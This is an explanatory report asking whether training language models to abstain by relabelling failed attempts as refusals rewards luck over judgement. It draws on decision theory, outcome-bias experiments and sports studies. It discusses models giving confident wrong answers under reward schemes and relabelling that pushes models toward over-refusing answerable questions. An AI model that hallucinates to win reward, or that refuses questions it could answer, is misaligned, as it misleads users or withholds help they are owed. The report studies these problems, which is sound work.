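# Does Relabelling Failed Attempts as Refusals Reward Luck over Judgement?

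## How a failed attempt becomes a lesson in refusing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give a fluent wrong answer where a careful person would say "I don't know". Abstention, or refusal, here means declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong, not turning down a harmful request. Researchers can train models to abstain, sometimes with examples made from the model's own mistakes. In outcome relabelling, the model attempts a question, a program checks the result against a known answer, and the researchers replace each failed attempt with a refusal.

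Suppose a model can correctly name a minor politician's birthplace 7 times in 10, so its success rate on the question, written p, is 0.7. The researchers ask it once. If the answer is right, they add the question and the correct town to the training set. If it is wrong, they add the question paired with "I don't know". The model and the question are the same in both cases, yet one example trains the model to answer and the other trains it to refuse. Does this method train a model on how likely its attempts were to succeed, or on how they happened to turn out?

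### Training and decoding

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Later training shapes how it responds to people.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply questions with target responses, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target. The usual quantity to minimise is

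L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁ to t_T are the tokens and P is the model's probability for a token given the ones before it. If the target is "I don't know", each update makes "I don't know" more probable after that question and, to some degree, after questions like it. The formula has no term for why somebody chose the target, or for how close the model was to a right answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses rather than from a fixed target. A program gives each response a number, called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more probable. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and reinforces the responses that lie above it. A kind of response that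 never appears in any group therefore gets no reinforcement, however high its reward would be.

What the model writes also depends on how it picks its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so repeating the question gives the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times to give Kalai's birthday only if known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

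Greedy decoding and sampling can lead to quite different conclusions about what a model can do. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's test items is a short Python function with a planted bug. Under greedy decoding, their model answers that the function is correct, but three of eight samples from the same model correctly name an input on which it fails. Anyone who looked only at the greedy answer would have concluded that the model couldn't find the bug. The "7 times in 10" figure for the birthplace question is a frequency over samples.

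### Why refusing needs teaching

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics or code gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A refusal gets the same reward as an error, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than refusing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way.

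OpenAI's web article on that research, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini refused 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

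There is evidence that training on such rewards makes models refuse less often. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer because a key fact is missing or a premise is false. They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and a later stage based on human preferences mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, lowered that share.

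Kirichenko and colleagues also report an average drop of 24% in two "reasoning" models compared with the models they came from. This figure is better known than the other, but it is less directly relevant to rewards because developers made both models largely by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with reinforcement learning and found that refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused only 1% of a set of unanswerable word problems after training. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the model refused 81%, while its accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems fell from 90% to 88%. So reinforcement learning need not reduce refusals. *Rewarding Efficient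 Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. Its experiments used rewards that favoured efficient reasoning and raised abstention in four model families by an average of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unanswerable questions are easy to label when building a training set. If someone has deleted a number from a word problem, every model should refuse it, so the builder can label the problem before any model has seen it. A question that is merely hard does have an answer, and whether a given model should attempt it depends on how often that model would get it right. Nobody can tell that from the question alone, but the model's own failures seem to provide an easy way to find out.

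Rewarding refusals can also fail for a practical reason. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Standard reward training cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals from 13.9% of responses to 0.3%. With a reward of 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, the model refused 0.5% of the time, and raising the reward for a refusal to 0.5 increased that only to 0.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model did respond to the first of these rewards, refusing about a quarter of the time. Guan and colleagues' explanation is that the smaller model so seldom refuses during training that the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce, so they create refusals for it to learn from.

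### Two ways to relabel a failure

The older procedure uses supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each question once from a set with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, they take the option with the highest probability, which amounts to greedy decoding. For open questions, they check whether the true answer appears in the first few tokens of the response. They put questions with matching answers in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set, then rewrite the targets and fine-tune the model on the result.

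R-Tuning rewrites its training targets in one of two ways, which summaries of the paper tend to conflate. The main version keeps the true answer in every target and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the question is in the certain or uncertain set. The variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of sixteen stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown" or "It is impossible to know". Only the variant is outcome relabelling in the strict sense, but in both versions a single result determines what the model learns to say about its own knowledge.

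The R-Tuning-R variant produces a model that refuses selectively. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions about topics such as citizenship and birthplace, the pretrained LLaMA-7B was right 38% of the time. After R-Tuning-R, it answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right. That is a respectable result for a method that uses one attempt per question, and any criticism of its labels has to account for it.

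Guan and colleagues carry the idea over to reinforcement learning, under the name hindsight refusal augmentation. Their model works through a puzzle in writing before it commits to an answer, and the procedure makes use of that working:

1. The model samples 16 attempts at a puzzle, at temperature 1.
2. A program grades them. A right answer earns +1, a refusal 0, a wrong answer −1.
3. For each wrong attempt, the researchers keep the reasoning up to the final answer and cut the answer off.
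4. In its place they insert an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:" and have the model add a short summary of what it tried.
5. This edited copy gets the refusal's reward of 0 and joins the training batch. The original failure stays in, with its −1.
6. GRPO updates the model on the enlarged batch.

Trained this way, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 37% of the time on Countdown with no loss of accuracy.

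Besides using a different algorithm, the procedure differs from R-Tuning-R in two ways. The refusal comes at the end of a long failed attempt, whereas in R-Tuning-R it comes directly after the question. The model also makes 16 attempts at each puzzle, so its successes are in the same batch as the relabelled failures. R-Tuning-R keeps only one result per question, so it doesn't record that a second attempt might have had the opposite result.

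Both are triggered by a single wrong answer. Guan and colleagues justify this by arguing that every failed attempt implicitly reveals "a situation where refusal would have been the appropriate action". That claim, which this report tests, is clearly true in hindsight, since a refusal would have earned 0 where the attempt earned −1. It is much less clear that refusing was the better choice before the attempt failed. Training depends on that being true, because a model facing a new question has no result to go on.

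The same paper uses a different standard to measure how well existing models judge their own limits. Guan and colleagues sample several responses to each question and class the question as solvable if more than half are right. They count a refusal on a solvable question as a fault, which they label "over-conservative". By that standard, a model that answers a question correctly 7 times in 10 should attempt it, but their training procedure would still write a refusal for each of its failures.

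### When an attempt is worth making

The cut-off at one half is not arbitrary, and it follows from the rewards. Let a right answer earn 1, a refusal r and a wrong answer −c. An attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

A refusal earns r for certain. Attempting is the better choice when p(1 + c) − c > r, which rearranges to

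p > (r + c) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. Hindsight refusal augmentation uses r = 0 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/2. *TIAR* (2026), another paper on training abstention, derives the same figure for these rewards and objects that it stays fixed however hard the training questions are. Guan and colleagues also tried a more generous reward, with r = 0.5 and c = 1, which raises the threshold to 3/4. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has r = 0 and c = 0, so its threshold is zero, which is the argument for always guessing.

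A penalty for errors can be equivalent to a bonus for refusals. Kalai and colleagues note that deducting 3 points for an error has the same effect on the choice between answering and refusing as giving 75% credit for a refusal and deducting nothing for errors. The formula gives a threshold of 3/4 in both cases.

| Right | Refusal | Wrong | Attempt threshold | Expected payoff of an attempt at p = 0.7 | Better choice at p = 0.7 |
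|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | attempt |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | attempt |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 | −0.2 | refuse |

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. In the version now commonly used, an error has a loss of 1, a correct classification has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of d, somewhere in between. The system should classify only if its most probable category has a probability above 1 − d. If we rescale the payoffs above so that a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of (1 − r)/(1 + c), and the threshold 1 − d is (r + c)/(1 + c), as before.

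*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for rejection is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. Likewise, a label for training a model to refuse can be correct without anyone knowing p exactly, as long as it reflects which side of the threshold p is on.

The estimate of p still has to fall on the right side of the threshold, however, and the rule takes p as given. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Trained models seem to follow the rule roughly when the rewards are clear. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, where its initial success rate was 0.701, and gave it one reward for "I don't know" and another for a right answer.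 When an attempt had the higher expected reward at the start of training, the model always ended up answering more than a fifth of the problems. When the reward for a right answer was low enough compared with the reward for refusing, the model ended up answering a fifth or fewer in every run. Because 0.701 is an average over many problems, the experiment tests the rule only in aggregate and doesn't show whether the model decides problem by problem.

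The right label for the birthplace question depends on the threshold, which the payoffs determine. At a threshold of one half, the model should attempt the question. Its 3 failures in 10 are then unlucky failures, meaning failures where p was above the threshold. Replacing them with "I don't know" pushes the model towards over-refusal, the habit of refusing questions it would probably have answered correctly. At a threshold of three quarters, the model should refuse, and the 7 right answers are misleading because they are lucky successes, meaning successes where p was below the threshold. Outcome relabelling assigns the same seven answers and three refusals in both cases, because it doesn't use r or c to choose the labels.

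## Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain, a standard objection to grading a choice by a single result is that a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one can turn out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this "a very familiar elementary point". Baron and Hershey found a version of it in Antoine Arnauld's logic textbook of 1662, in which Arnauld complains that people censure those who acted as wisely as the circumstances allowed and then had bad luck.

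On this view, a decision is good if it was the best choice given what could be known before the result. If the attempt threshold is one half, attempting a question is a good decision when p is 0.7 and a bad one when p is 0.2.

| Decision to attempt | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good (p = 0.7) | deserved success, 70% of attempts | unlucky failure, 30% of attempts |
| Bad (p = 0.2) | lucky success, 20% of attempts | deserved failure, 80% of attempts |

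Someone who sees only the result knows the column and has to guess the row.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments

Baron and Hershey asked whether people outside decision analysis judge decisions separately from their outcomes. They looked for outcome bias in cases where the judge has all the relevant information that the decision maker had, plus the result. If the rating still depends on the result, the judge is biased. Without that shared information, a lower rating after a bad result would not be enough to show bias, because the result might be evidence about the decision. A patient's death, for example, could suggest that the surgeon ignored a warning sign.

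They also had to rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a result was after learning that it happened, so they told their subjects the probabilities.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and was instructed to judge the thinking behind the decision.

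| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a worthless test for an infection | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing between two tests, disease A found | −0.07 | −1.30 |
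| Choosing between two tests, disease B found | −0.22 | −1.35 |

The average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failure higher in 9%. They rated the rest equally, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The largest gaps are in the last two rows, where the physician picked one of two tests that were equally good on the numbers given, and students graded that choice by how a later operation went.

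The second experiment repeated the surgery cases with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 4.97 points for physicians' decisions and 4.15 for patients'. The experiment also included a case about a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer. She and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, so the X-ray cannot justify treatment and the physician should skip it. Students rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. Students therefore preferred the wrong decision whether or not she had cancer, and they rated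 both decisions lower when she did.

A medical story leaves some doubt about whether the reader has all the facts, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Over four such pairs, the gap averaged 9.91 points, about twice the gap for surgery in the second experiment, which used the same scale.

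If the man takes the sure $200, he still finds out what the wheel would have given him. Students rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Taking the sure money is the choice in these experiments most like a model's refusal, and students judged it partly by how the declined gamble would have turned out.

Perhaps the students took "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. To check, Baron and Hershey also asked 29 students in the fourth experiment to predict the physician's future competence, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told the students that hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the physician knew nothing relevant that the students didn't. Baron and Hershey then dropped the ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining ratings still showed a gap of 2.90 points for the decision and 3.41 for competence.

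In the fifth experiment, 111 students read about a fellow student who picks a deck of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. One deck has 26 red and 26 black cards. The other, the mystery deck, has an unknown mix. The fellow student draws from one deck and then from the other, and either wins both times or loses both times. Each reader saw only one version and then said whether they would let this person choose for them again, for various payments.

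When the fellow student had started with the mystery deck and won, 13 readers became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had made the better decisions. The student switched decks in both versions, but a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay.

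### What people say about outcomes

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should take the outcome into account when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but those four still rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

A few students in the fourth experiment and its pilot defended using outcomes to judge decisions. Some treated luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others followed the rule that a result is a sign of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey call this a generally good rule, but they designed their cases so that it didn't apply, and they think its overuse is one of the main explanations for the bias. They also suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments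 against operating. Students' ratings of the arguments supported this for physicians' surgical decisions but not for patients' decisions or for testing, so it only partly explains the effect.

These are small samples of students from one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, then repeated the heart-surgery cases online with 692 participants. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

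Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. They warn against a direct comparison because the original figures come from people who rated both versions. Their own procedure may also have enlarged the effect, since participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before rating anything, which drew attention to the outcome they were supposed to ignore.

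The replication added three measures. After a success, participants considered the decision maker more responsible for the decision (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to think that most people would have chosen the same (4.04 against 3.78 out of 5). The third measure was whether the outcome should count at all, and the results differ sharply from the original. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes", and only 44 of 705 people said that it probably or definitely should not count. (The paper's discussion once describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which reverses its own results.) Even these 44 people gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 against 0.96.

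Baron and Hershey's students mostly fell short of a standard they accepted, whereas most of the online participants did not accept it. The online participants may have been justifying the ratings they had just given, because the question always came after the ratings. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain those ratings in their own words, only 116 of 705 mentioned the outcome. But many people may also sincerely think that results are a proper test of decisions, and in everyday life they have a fair case.

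### Luck in professional sport

Outside the laboratory, the person judging a decision seldom has all the information that the decision maker had. So field researchers look for results that differ almost entirely by chance, which are common in professional sport.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) studied 5,661 games of American professional football. A one-point win and a one-point loss are about equally informative about a team's future success, but coaches kept more closely to their mix of passing and running after narrow wins than after narrow losses. They also revised their attacking strategy after defeats that were the defence's fault.

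Lefgren and colleagues describe such a coach with a distorted form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let π be the coach's probability that the current plan is better than the alternative, and M the points margin in the latest game. If we leave out the chance that conditions change between games, the correct revision is

new odds = π / (1 − π) × P(M | current plan is better) / P(M | other plan is better).

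The margin already shows whether the team won or lost. A biased coach counts the result again, multiplying the odds by a factor k > 1 after a win and dividing them by k after a loss. Suppose the coach starts with π = 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and the team loses by a margin that is equally likely under either plan. The odds should stay at 1.5, but if k is 2 they fall to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, and the coach abandons a plan that was still probably the better one.

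The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* analysed more than 20,000 NBA basketball games. Price gives the main figures in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that had won by one point and teams that had lost by one point had almost identical records over the five games before and the five after.

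A second test used free throws, which the other team's players take unopposed. If opponents scored 80% of them rather than 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but a coach has practically no control over how well opponents shoot free throws. According to BYU News, published by the three economists' university, hasty adjustments after close losses led to about one extra defeat per team each season. Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication* (2023), found the same pattern again in the NBA, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

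*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares football (soccer) players whose shots hit the frame of the goal and went in with players whose shots hit it and bounced away. The data included more than 13,000 such shots, according to The Conversation, and 10,679 of them bounced away. The University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page is a professor, reports no significant difference in average performance between the two groups. Managers nevertheless gave the scorers significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them more highly.

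Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, did much the same for baseball, using 15,703 balls that came down within 20 feet of the outfield wall. A ball that clears the wall is a home run, and one that a fielder catches is an out. Batters in the two groups had nearly the same season-to-date batting averages, 0.256 and 0.257, but those who hit a home run were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game. The advantage shrank over time but lasted at least ten games. It was smaller under more experienced managers, which suggests that people can partly unlearn the bias or that knowing the players better reduces it.

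Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, measured football managers' luck by injuries to opposing teams' key players in Europe's top five leagues. Clubs were more likely to dismiss unlucky managers, particularly when results were below the club's expectations.

None of these studies shows outcome bias as cleanly as a roulette wheel does. A home run has probably travelled slightly further than a near miss, so it may be weak evidence about the batter. Jedelhauser and colleagues acknowledge that club boards may act partly to appease others, and a board that dismisses a manager to calm angry fans has not necessarily misjudged him. The field evidence suggests that the laboratory effect is not limited to students with nothing at stake, but the evidence that people misjudge decisions even with full information comes from experiments. Jedelhauser and colleagues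 cite one by Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in which people punished others for bad luck even though they could observe both effort and luck perfectly. Experiments in Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026) also found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

The experiment most relevant to training is one in which people act on their own results. Ratner and Herbst (2005), as described by Lefgren and colleagues, offered students two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most chose that one. When these students chose again after learning how their investment had done, 23% of those with a bad result switched to the one with the lower expected return, compared with 2% of those with a good result.

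### When a bad result is fair evidence

In the introduction to their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably use the result as a clue. Lefgren and colleagues give the example of someone who discovers massive mould just after buying a house and suspects that the seller knew more than she disclosed. Results also help people estimate the chances in similar situations later. A red card from the mystery deck is evidence that the deck contains many red cards, while one from the ordinary deck adds no information because everyone already knows that half its cards are red.

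This point led to a dispute. Hershey and Baron (1992) asked in *Judgment by outcomes* when such judgement is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their criticism as saying that research in this area had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz replied that people's use of outcomes is worth studying whether or not it is a bias, and that Hershey and Baron's argument relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent".

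If bad decisions fail more often than good ones, a failure makes it more likely that the decision was bad, and we can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule. But a failure doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Concluding that it must have been, because bad decisions have bad results, is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent.

Suppose an operation is worth having if its chance of success is above 60%. Of every 100 patients a physician operates on, 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 50% chance. The physician has scans that distinguish the two groups, so operating on the 20 is a bad decision. A reviewer knows these proportions but has not seen the scans.

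| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decision (90% chance) | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad decision (50% chance) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The reviewer is right to think worse of a decision when the operation fails. Before hearing how the operation went, the reviewer should put the probability that the decision was bad at 20%. Of the 18 failures, 10 came from bad decisions, so after a failure the probability rises to 10/18, or 56%. After a success it falls to 10/82, or 12%.

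Now suppose the reviewer sees the scan, which shows a 90% chance. The decision belongs in the top row whatever happened next. A reviewer who still marks it down because the patient was one of the unlucky 8 is showing outcome bias.

Even without the scan, the failure does not settle what to do next time. Imagine another patient with exactly the same chance of success as the one whose operation failed. The reviewer doesn't know whether that chance is 90% or 50%, and should estimate it at

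8/18 × 0.9 + 10/18 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The revised estimate is lower than the 0.82 the reviewer would have given before the failure, but it is still above 0.6, so this patient should have the operation. A hospital that refused any type of operation that had just failed would turn this patient away. The reviewer can fairly use the failure to revise an estimate, but the failure alone is not enough evidence to decide whether to operate.

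Outcome relabelling lets one failure decide the label. Whether that amounts to outcome bias depends on whether there was other evidence about p when the label was assigned. In R-Tuning-R, the researchers ask each question once, so, like the reviewer without the scan, they have only the result to go on, and a wrong answer is real evidence that p is low. Guan and colleagues have 16 results for each puzzle, enough for at least a rough estimate of p, but they write a refusal for each failure regardless of how the other attempts went.

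## What counts as luck when a model answers a question

A reviewer who has seen a patient's scan and one who hasn't can give different probabilities that the same operation will succeed, and both can be right. A model's success rate also depends on the information considered. Let p(I) be the probability that an attempt is right given information I. To test whether a failure was unlucky or a success was lucky, we then compare p(I), rather than p alone, with the attempt threshold.

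Whether a result counts as luck depends on what the person judging it knows. Someone who knew the model's weights, the random numbers that will pick its tokens and the correct answer could work out the result in advance, so p would be 0 or 1 and no result would count as luck. Someone who knew only that the model gets 60% of trivia questions right would set p to 0.6 for every question and, at a threshold of one half, would call every failure unlucky. Neither estimate of p is much use for deciding what to teach the model.

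Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, choose a level in between. Their expected success rate is

s(π, q) = E[1(a is right)], with the answer a drawn from π(· | q),

where q is the question, π is the model together with its decoding settings, and 1(…) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They estimate it by drawing several answers and taking the share that are right, using 50 draws for small models and 5 for the largest. Because π includes the decoding settings, one model can have two success rates on the same question.

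### Three moments before the grade

A model gains information as it works. We can assess p after the model has read the question, after it has reasoned but before it answers, or after it has written an answer but before anyone grades it. All three moments are "ex ante", so the term is ambiguous unless we specify which.

Suppose a model has to work out how many coaches a school should hire for a trip. In 6 attempts out of 10 it sets the problem up properly, and 90% of those attempts reach the right answer. In the other 4 it leaves out the teachers' seats, and only 15% of those reach the right answer, because the model occasionally corrects the omission. Given the question alone, the probability of a right answer, p, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Now suppose that in one attempt the model leaves out the teachers and then writes "31.5 coaches".

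| Moment | Information | p | Better choice at a threshold of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading | the question | 0.60 | attempt |
| After reasoning | the question and reasoning that leaves out the teachers | 0.15 | refuse |
| After writing | all of that and the answer "31.5 coaches" | about 0 | withhold the answer |

This failure is bad luck if we judge it from the question, but deserved if we judge it from the reasoning. Anyone who reads the answer can see that it's wrong without knowing the right one, because it includes half a coach and coaches can only be hired whole.

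A training label should be judged by p at the point where the model would have to refuse. In R-Tuning-R, that point is straight after the question, so its labels should be judged by p given the question. In Guan and colleagues' procedure, it is the end of the reasoning, where p may be much lower. A refusal can therefore be a mistake in one method and correct in the other, even if both start from the same failure.

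Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how p changes during reasoning. They cut off a model's written reasoning partway through, had the model finish it 128 times and counted the right answers. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success dropped when the model tried an inequality that led nowhere, recovered when it found a symmetry, and rose again after simple arithmetic that it usually gets wrong. Such swings are common, since only 15% to 45% of successful responses, depending on the model, showed a steady rise. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) found that a fair number of wrong responses contained points at which the model would probably have been right if it had stopped and answered.

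For a model that uses tools, the information includes whatever the tools have returned. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines a model's confidence at each step as the probability of eventual success given the history so far. The paper uses this definition rather than the probability that the current step is correct, because several routes may lead to a solution.

Once an answer is written, it is either right or wrong, and we learn nothing more about it by drawing more samples. The only uncertainty left is the judge's, and p becomes the share of right answers among those that look the same to the judge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave separate names to the probabilities before and after an answer is written. P(IK), for "I know", is a model's probability that it will answer a question correctly, and P(True)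 is its probability that a particular written answer is correct.

### Where the chance comes from

Random sampling is the most obvious source of luck. In the coach example, a different draw of tokens would have led the model to count the teachers.

A guess can also happen to be correct. Bachmann and colleagues show a response in which Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without making progress, then correctly answers "80". The measured chance of success stays flat until the end, when it jumps. They found such late jumps, which they link almost entirely to guessing, in 20% of the successful responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B but in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided multiple-choice questions because they make lucky guesses more likely.

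Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, but that answer can still be a lucky guess. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. When they asked Mistral 7B for A. A. Milne's year of birth, it answered 1892 instead of 1882. It correctly gave 1948 for the actor Jim Carter, although a score computed from its internal state put that question among the least promising of those it got right. The score can't prove that the model was guessing. But suppose a model is equally unsure about ten questions and gets two of them right. Those two answers are lucky, even though repeating the questions would never change them, because the chance lies in which questions were asked.

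The grader is sometimes wrong. In *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o mini both graded a model's answers to three sets of mathematics problems, and their grades agreed on 90.9% to 94.8% of the answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), using a different rule to pick out the final answer changed 77 of 1,745 grades.

These error rates matter most on questions that the model should attempt. Suppose a grader is wrong 7% of the time, whether the answer is right or not. If p is 0.95, the grader marks 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.93 = 11.3% of attempts as failures, and 59% of those are right answers. If p is 0.5, only 7% of them are. So on the questions a model answers most reliably, most of the refusals produced by outcome relabelling with this grader would replace correct answers.

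If a question is badly stated, an answer can pass a flawless check without solving the intended problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra open conjectures in geometry and verified its proofs by computer. Two of its 11 apparent solutions took advantage of conditions the researchers had left out, so they solved the problems as written but not as intended.

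Finally, the equipment can fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports losing one question in 600 to a memory error on a graphics processor. Far more answers, 26.5%, ran into the maximum length set by the researchers. A program that counted every such answer as a failure would teach the model to refuse questions because of the length limit. Breakdowns and limits belong in p only if the model's users will meet them too. A search tool that often times out in normal use lowers the chance of success, but a one-off crash during training is irrelevant to what the model should do later.

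### Five cases

The cases below use invented numbers and a threshold of three quarters. If the threshold were one half, a coin-flip guess would have a chance of being right equal to the threshold, and either target would do. The second column of probabilities takes into account a quick look at the answer and any error messages, but not at the answer key.

| Case | p given the question | p after writing and a quick check | Target under outcome relabelling | Target under the attempt threshold |
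|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin-flip guess that is right | 0.50 | 0.50 | the guessed answer | refuse |
| A sound method with a rare slip | 0.95 | 0.95 | refuse | attempt |
| A wrong sum that a quick check would expose | 0.90 | about 0 | refuse | attempt, but withhold this answer |
| A timed-out tool | 0.94 | 0.20 | refuse | attempt, but refuse if the tool stays down |
| A false belief that gives the same wrong answer every time | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |

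The coin flip is a lucky success because the model had no information about the yes-or-no question. Keeping its answer as a target trains the model to guess on similar questions.

A rare slip is bad luck. For example, a model might miscopy one digit in a long derivation, where finding the error would take as much work as the derivation did. The model would have had no good reason to refuse at any point before grading.

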